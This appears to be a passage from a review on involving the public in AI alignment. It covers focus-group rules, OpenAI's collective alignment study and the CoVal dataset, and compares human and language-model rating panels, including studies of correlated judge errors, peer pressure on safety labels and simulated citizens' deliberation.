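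### Rules from focus groups

In *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), 44 Americans joined eight moderated video sessions. Each session drew its participants from one of four groups: women, Latinos, African Americans or Southeast Asians. Participants first rated sample chatbot conversations alone, then discussed them for 90 minutes without having to agree, and privately rated each one again. Two researchers turned the participants' objections into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules matched what people had said.

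In one sample, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry ruled out a scholarship. A participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from pursuing higher education. Participants in several sessions complained about similar guesses, which led to a rule against assuming anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions. A label of "inappropriate" alone would not have shown why they objected.

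Bergman and colleagues sorted these rules and three developers' rules by theme.

| Theme | STELA | Claude (Anthropic) | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |

The low share for avoiding harm may come from the choice of samples. The researchers left out strongly toxic conversations to spare participants, who therefore had less reason to ask for rules against toxicity. The emphasis on impartiality is better supported, because Huang and colleagues found the same emphasis with a different method and a much larger sample. STELA produced rules but did not train a model, so we don't know whether its rules would reduce harm.

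### OpenAI's collective alignment work

In a 2025 study, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of up to 20 prompts and explain their rankings. Participants worked alone. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on intended behavior, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

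Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To reduce these disagreements, a reasoning model and a researcher separately drafted changes to the Spec, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that participants also supported allowing more tailored political content and erotica for adults, but OpenAI rejected the first, citing the risk of mass individual targeting, and postponed the second.

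Participants had judged each prompt on its own, without being asked to consider large-scale persuasion. Hearing the argument about scale might have changed their minds about tailored political content. A deliberative poll could have tested this, but OpenAI weighed the argument internally instead.

The sequel, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published the reasons behind people's rankings. For each prompt, participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full version keeps some 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and adds up the weights of those that a response meets:

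weight of a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 10, while one that a single person writes and rates at 8 has a weight of 8, so individuals keep a good deal of influence. A core version cuts each list to at most four popular criteria that don't conflict.

In a test with new responses, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. The core version did as well as the full one, but it could still have dropped minority views, because an average ranking has already smoothed most of them away. On a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted relevant Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked, but the core list mentions neither preference.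 Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a dataset and a way to score models, and don't report training a model on it.

### Written rules or labels

One advantage of a written rule is that people can read it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that this makes a model's values easier to debate than the choices of crowdworkers. A rule also covers cases that no rater has seen. A reward model trained on labels may learn things nobody intended, such as flattery of the user. As a remedy, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) translates the reward model back into readable criteria.

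Labels preserve proportions better than rules do. If 70 percent of people want a chatbot to stay neutral on some question, training on everyone's labels can keep that split. A rule to stay neutral, applied consistently, produces the same labels as if everyone had wanted neutrality. If the rule misses the cutoff, the 70 percent have no influence. As a compromise, Huang and colleagues mention keeping every statement and using the popular ones more often in training, but they didn't try it.

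People can also agree on a rule but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone may want an unbiased chatbot, but a conservative and a liberal may pick different responses as the unbiased one. The high agreement on principles that Huang and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that people would agree on preference pairs. In Constitutional AI, the language model decides which response better follows the rule, and if it misapplies the rule, it repeats the mistake in all the labels. Adding participants to the vote does not correct this. A developer could check for such mistakes by giving a sample of pairs to the people who voted for the rule and comparing their choices with the model's.

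### The step left to the developer

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, divide alignment into collecting people's values, reconciling them into a target for training, and training the model. The public took part mainly in collecting values. Researchers did most of the reconciling, since they wrote the formulas, set the cutoffs and usually decided the final text.

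| Project | What the group's input changed | Who wrote the final text | Did participants judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | A statement for that group | A language model | Yes, by rating it |
| Habermas Machine | A statement for that group | A language model | Yes, by ranking and criticizing it |
| Collective Constitutional AI | The training of an experimental model | Participants, with researchers merging and rewording | No, only the original statements |
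| STELA | A set of rules, but no model | Researchers | No, outside experts did |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | The Model Spec | OpenAI | No |

These choices can matter as much as who is on the panel. Huang and colleagues, for example, set their cutoff so the public's constitution would have 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. That made the two models easier to compare, but a stricter or looser cutoff would have produced a different constitution from the same votes.

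A developer sometimes has good reason to overrule the public. Bergman and colleagues' expert reviewers found tensions between what participants wanted and legal or human-rights standards. But Coyne's authority model requires a developer to agree to follow the panel. A company that reviews each proposal and keeps a veto is instead treating public input as evidence. It could come closer to sharing authority by stating in advance the grounds on which it may refuse a proposal and by letting participants vote on the final wording. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with the people whose views they were meant to express.

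## Panels made up of language models

In Constitutional AI, a language model applies the written rules, and many developers now use models for ordinary preference labeling too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward model training data in which more than a dozen language models labeled preference pairs, following nearly the same guideline as the human raters. In *TaP* (2025), at least five different models compare each pair of responses.

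*JudgePanel* (2026) had language models discuss pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which answer is better, and trained a smaller judge model on 8,500 of the transcripts. It kept only discussions that ended in the visitor's choice, so the training data excluded every case where the panel disagreed with the visitor, even reasonably.

A developer who uses model raters still has to choose the panel's members and decide whether they see one another's answers. Models are cheap enough that the developer can try many panels, but the results may not predict what people would do.

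### Twenty models judging one another

*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with a large, mixed panel. Twenty models from eight organizations each wrote five personal dilemmas, responded to all 100, and compared every model's responses with those of a reference model. As a check, 102 people compared responses from nine of the models.

The council's ranking of those nine models had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. A sub-council of the smallest models reached 0.88. Two more swaps between neighboring models in the ranking would produce a difference of that size. DBRX, one of the council's members, came about as close to the human ranking on its own as the full council did.

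With a majority vote on each comparison, the council told models apart as well as the best single judge did. For 73.7 percent of pairs of models, the margins of error around their scores didn't overlap, compared with 53.3 percent for the average single judge. Counting all twenty models' votes as separate evidence raised the council's figure to 90.5 percent, which made its advantage over single judges look larger.

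On individual comparisons, people agreed with one another only 51.9 percent of the time and with the council's majority 54.2 percent. This is compatible with the high correlation. If people prefer one model's responses to another's 55 percent of the time, two people will agree on barely half of the comparisons, but a thousand comparisons will still show which model they prefer. A reward model also averages over many labels, but it has to learn which response people prefer for a particular prompt, and a ranking of nine models doesn't test that.

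Twelve of the twenty models scored their own responses higher than the council did. Leaving out these self-judgments barely changed the ranking, so a mixed panel seems to correct well for favoritism that differs between members, but it can't remove a bias that the setup creates in every member. The top-ranked model was a larger model from the same family as the reference model, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this gave it an unfair advantage.

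### Changing the judge of legal answers

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different model rater would have produced different training data. Four models answered 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using passages that sometimes lacked the necessary information. A judge model labeled whether each of the 2,400 responses attempted an answer and, if so, whether the answer was supported by the passages, correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these labels into 1,220 preference pairs. When three other judge models relabeled the responses, 91.7 percent of the pairs kept their direction and 1.2 percent reversed.

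Most of the pairs, however, were easy to judge. In 957 of them, one response attempted an answer and the other did not, and 99.8 percent of these pairs kept their direction. The other 263 pairs differed in support, correctness or completeness. By subtraction, only about 62 percent of those kept their direction. Most of the rest presumably became ties, since so few pairs reversed.

The judges agreed least on whether the passages supported an answer. They gave the same label 84.3 percent of the time, but 86 percent of responses were labeled "fully supported", so chance alone would produce 74.7 percent agreement and κ is only 0.379. The labels, which no legal expert checked, were therefore least reliable on the mistake lawyers worry about most, a plausible answer that goes beyond its sources.

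High agreement among language models doesn't show that they judge as people do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people assessed legal reasoning about human-rights cases. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did, but even the closest model's ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with the human ranking.

### Nine raters worth two

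In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 preference pairs with known answers. By the formula for correlated errors, the nine models were equivalent to about two independent raters. Their majority vote was right on 92.7 percent of the pairs, compared with 95.5 percent for the best single model and 99.5 percent for a simulated panel with the same skills but independent errors. On three sets of questions about the meaning of sentences, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while samples of ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8.

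Choosing models from different companies helped little. On one of the sentence tasks, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of models from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more than using only strong ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 percent accuracy on one set of pairs but shared so many errors that they counted as 1.4 independent raters. A panel of six frontier models counted as 1.9, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5 percent against 93.3). On a second set, about safety, the small models were nearly as accurate as the frontier ones, and the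 mixed panel did best. The extra independence helped only when the added models were about as accurate as the original ones. Otherwise, they could outvote the better models, as two weaker colleagues can outvote a human expert.

### When every rater sees the same wrong label

Raters who discuss an item also see one another's answers. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested how this can affect a vote. Six open models judged whether items such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" were unsafe. They then judged each item again after a message in which six invented peers all gave the wrong label, without reasons. In a control condition, the six peers abstained. The panel flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of the six models did.

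| What the models saw | False alarms, average model | False alarms, panel |
|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting helps in the first two rows because the mistaken votes often number fewer than four. It does not help in the third, where the message changes most of the votes. If six models each independently flagged a harmless item with probability 0.875, at least four would flag it 97 percent of the time. The actual figure was 100 percent because several models flagged nearly everything.

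No voting rule can correct an error that all the raters share. If six models all mislabel a safe item as "unsafe", even a unanimity requirement accepts the wrong label. Giving better raters more weight doesn't help when they are wrong too. In Kohli's tests, the reliable weighting methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when they could use the answer key to set the weights. Correcting a shared error therefore requires information from outside the vote. A developer could compare the labels with those the models gave before they saw the message, or follow Hossain and colleagues' advice to look for shared mistakes on a small set of items with trusted labels.

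Peer pressure mostly pushed models toward "unsafe". Models switched in 75 percent of cases when their peers contradicted them with "unsafe", but in only 17 percent when the peers said "safe". The panel therefore missed only slightly more harmful items than it did with silent peers (7.7 percent, up from 6.3). A reward model trained on these labels would learn to give lower scores to harmless answers.

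These were fairly small models, and the peers were lines of text that offered no arguments. Hu and Qu also tested four OpenAI models on about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. GPT-4o mini changed 78 to 95 percent of its correct labels, while GPT-4.1 mini changed only 8 to 20 percent, so a developer would have to test each model it plans to use. The second row of the table is also a reason for caution, because false alarms rose by 20 points when the peers had said nothing.

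Exchanging reasons doesn't reliably help models either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human and model judges followed a debate and then deliberated. Among models primed toward the right answer, accuracy rose from 84 to 99 percent after the debate, then fell to 88 percent after deliberation. Among models primed toward a wrong answer, it rose from 22 to 33 percent, then fell to 24 percent. People in the corresponding groups kept improving, from 65 to 70 percent and from 33 to 42 percent. The human gains are small, though. The percentages are consistent with groups of 57 and 48 people, which would mean seven more correct judgments in total.

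### A simulated citizens' panel

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* imitated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. It built 498 agents with each of six language models and gave each agent a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then talked in groups of six for three rounds. In a control condition, the same agents wrote three contributions without seeing anyone else's.

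| Share in favor of resuming, among those who chose a side | Before information | After information | After discussion | After writing without peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | Not tested |
| Agents, lowest to highest model | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% | 28–49% |

The real panel favored resuming throughout, while all six models ended with a majority for halting. Every model could name the panel's actual recommendation when asked directly, so ignorance of the outcome doesn't explain the difference. The agents reached similar positions when they wrote alone, so they didn't need to interact to change their positions. They were less likely to accept an argument labeled as another participant's than the same argument with no source. When the argument was labeled as coming from their own earlier turn, 81 to 93 percent switched sides.

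That seems to conflict with Hu and Qu's result, in which models went along with peers that offered no reasons, but the experiments used different models, and six unanimous verdicts are a different kind of cue from one participant's argument. Neither experiment supports a general rule about how much models conform.

The comparison somewhat favored the Korean participants, who had a three-day session with experts and moderators, while the agents had short summaries and three turns each. But most of the models were already far off before any discussion, and the same researchers found similar faults when they asked 640 invented Korean citizens about eight other policy questions. In 110 comparisons, the real survey showed one demographic group favoring a policy more than another, and the agents differed in the same direction in 49 of them. Agents also varied too little within groups. Two agents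 of the same sex, age, education and region picked an identical pair of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people. Filling a panel's quotas with invented citizens would therefore lose both the differences between groups and the variety within them.

### Polite discussions among near-copies

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares people and models on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, using 1,980 runs with five agents each. The models' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automatic measure of justification and respect, compared with 2.98 for a human deliberative poll. The models might seem to deliberate about as well as people if judged by the transcripts alone.

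Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. The index is high when any two people are about as similar in their rankings as in their ratings, even if they disagree about both. The index rose by 0.099 on average in the human assemblies and by 0.029 in the model groups given detailed instructions on how to deliberate. In the model groups, it rose most on a practical question about a bridge and fell on contested ones, such as a Swiss health-care reform and a policy on begging. With only 12 topics, these differences between topics are suggestive at best.

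Before discussion, the models' opinions were about a third as spread out as people's. Discussion brought people's opinions closer together but moved the models' slightly further apart. Part of the reason is probably that in most runs the five agents were copies of one model with the same instructions and no randomness in their answers, so they had little room to converge. Mixing models from different companies increased the initial spread only from about 6.5 to 9.5, compared with 18.8 for people.

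In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents contrasting viewpoints drawn from real participants' answers. This raised the spread above the human level but didn't improve the index. The agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies, whereas people in the same assemblies had come to agree more about policies than about considerations. A developer can prompt models to disagree, but this small pilot provides no evidence that they will then resolve their disagreements as people do.

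### What to try on models first

Researchers can use a panel of models to cheaply find faults that don't depend on who the raters are. They can check whether the software forms groups correctly, whether the discussion runs over the time allowed, and whether the analysis can recover preferences they built into the agents. They could also rehearse the missing comparison between reward models trained on labels from before and after a discussion. The result would apply only to model raters, but researchers would learn how many pairs the comparison needs before paying for human discussions.

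Models may also help prepare a briefing. Over the course of a debate, the simulated Korean citizens nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers suggest using such debates to find arguments, but they had no record of what real participants had argued, so they couldn't check which reasons were missing. People from the groups concerned would need to review the resulting list of arguments.

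Language models can't yet replace people for predicting how a public divides, which way discussion will move it, or how a different mix of members will change what each person says. Sommers's White jurors changed their votes because of who was sitting with them, and none of these simulations has reproduced an effect like that. If one discussion format works better than another in a pilot with models, the developer still has to test both on people. A modest number of items is enough to start, and if the two tests differ on which format works better, the pilot was not a useful guide to the human panel.
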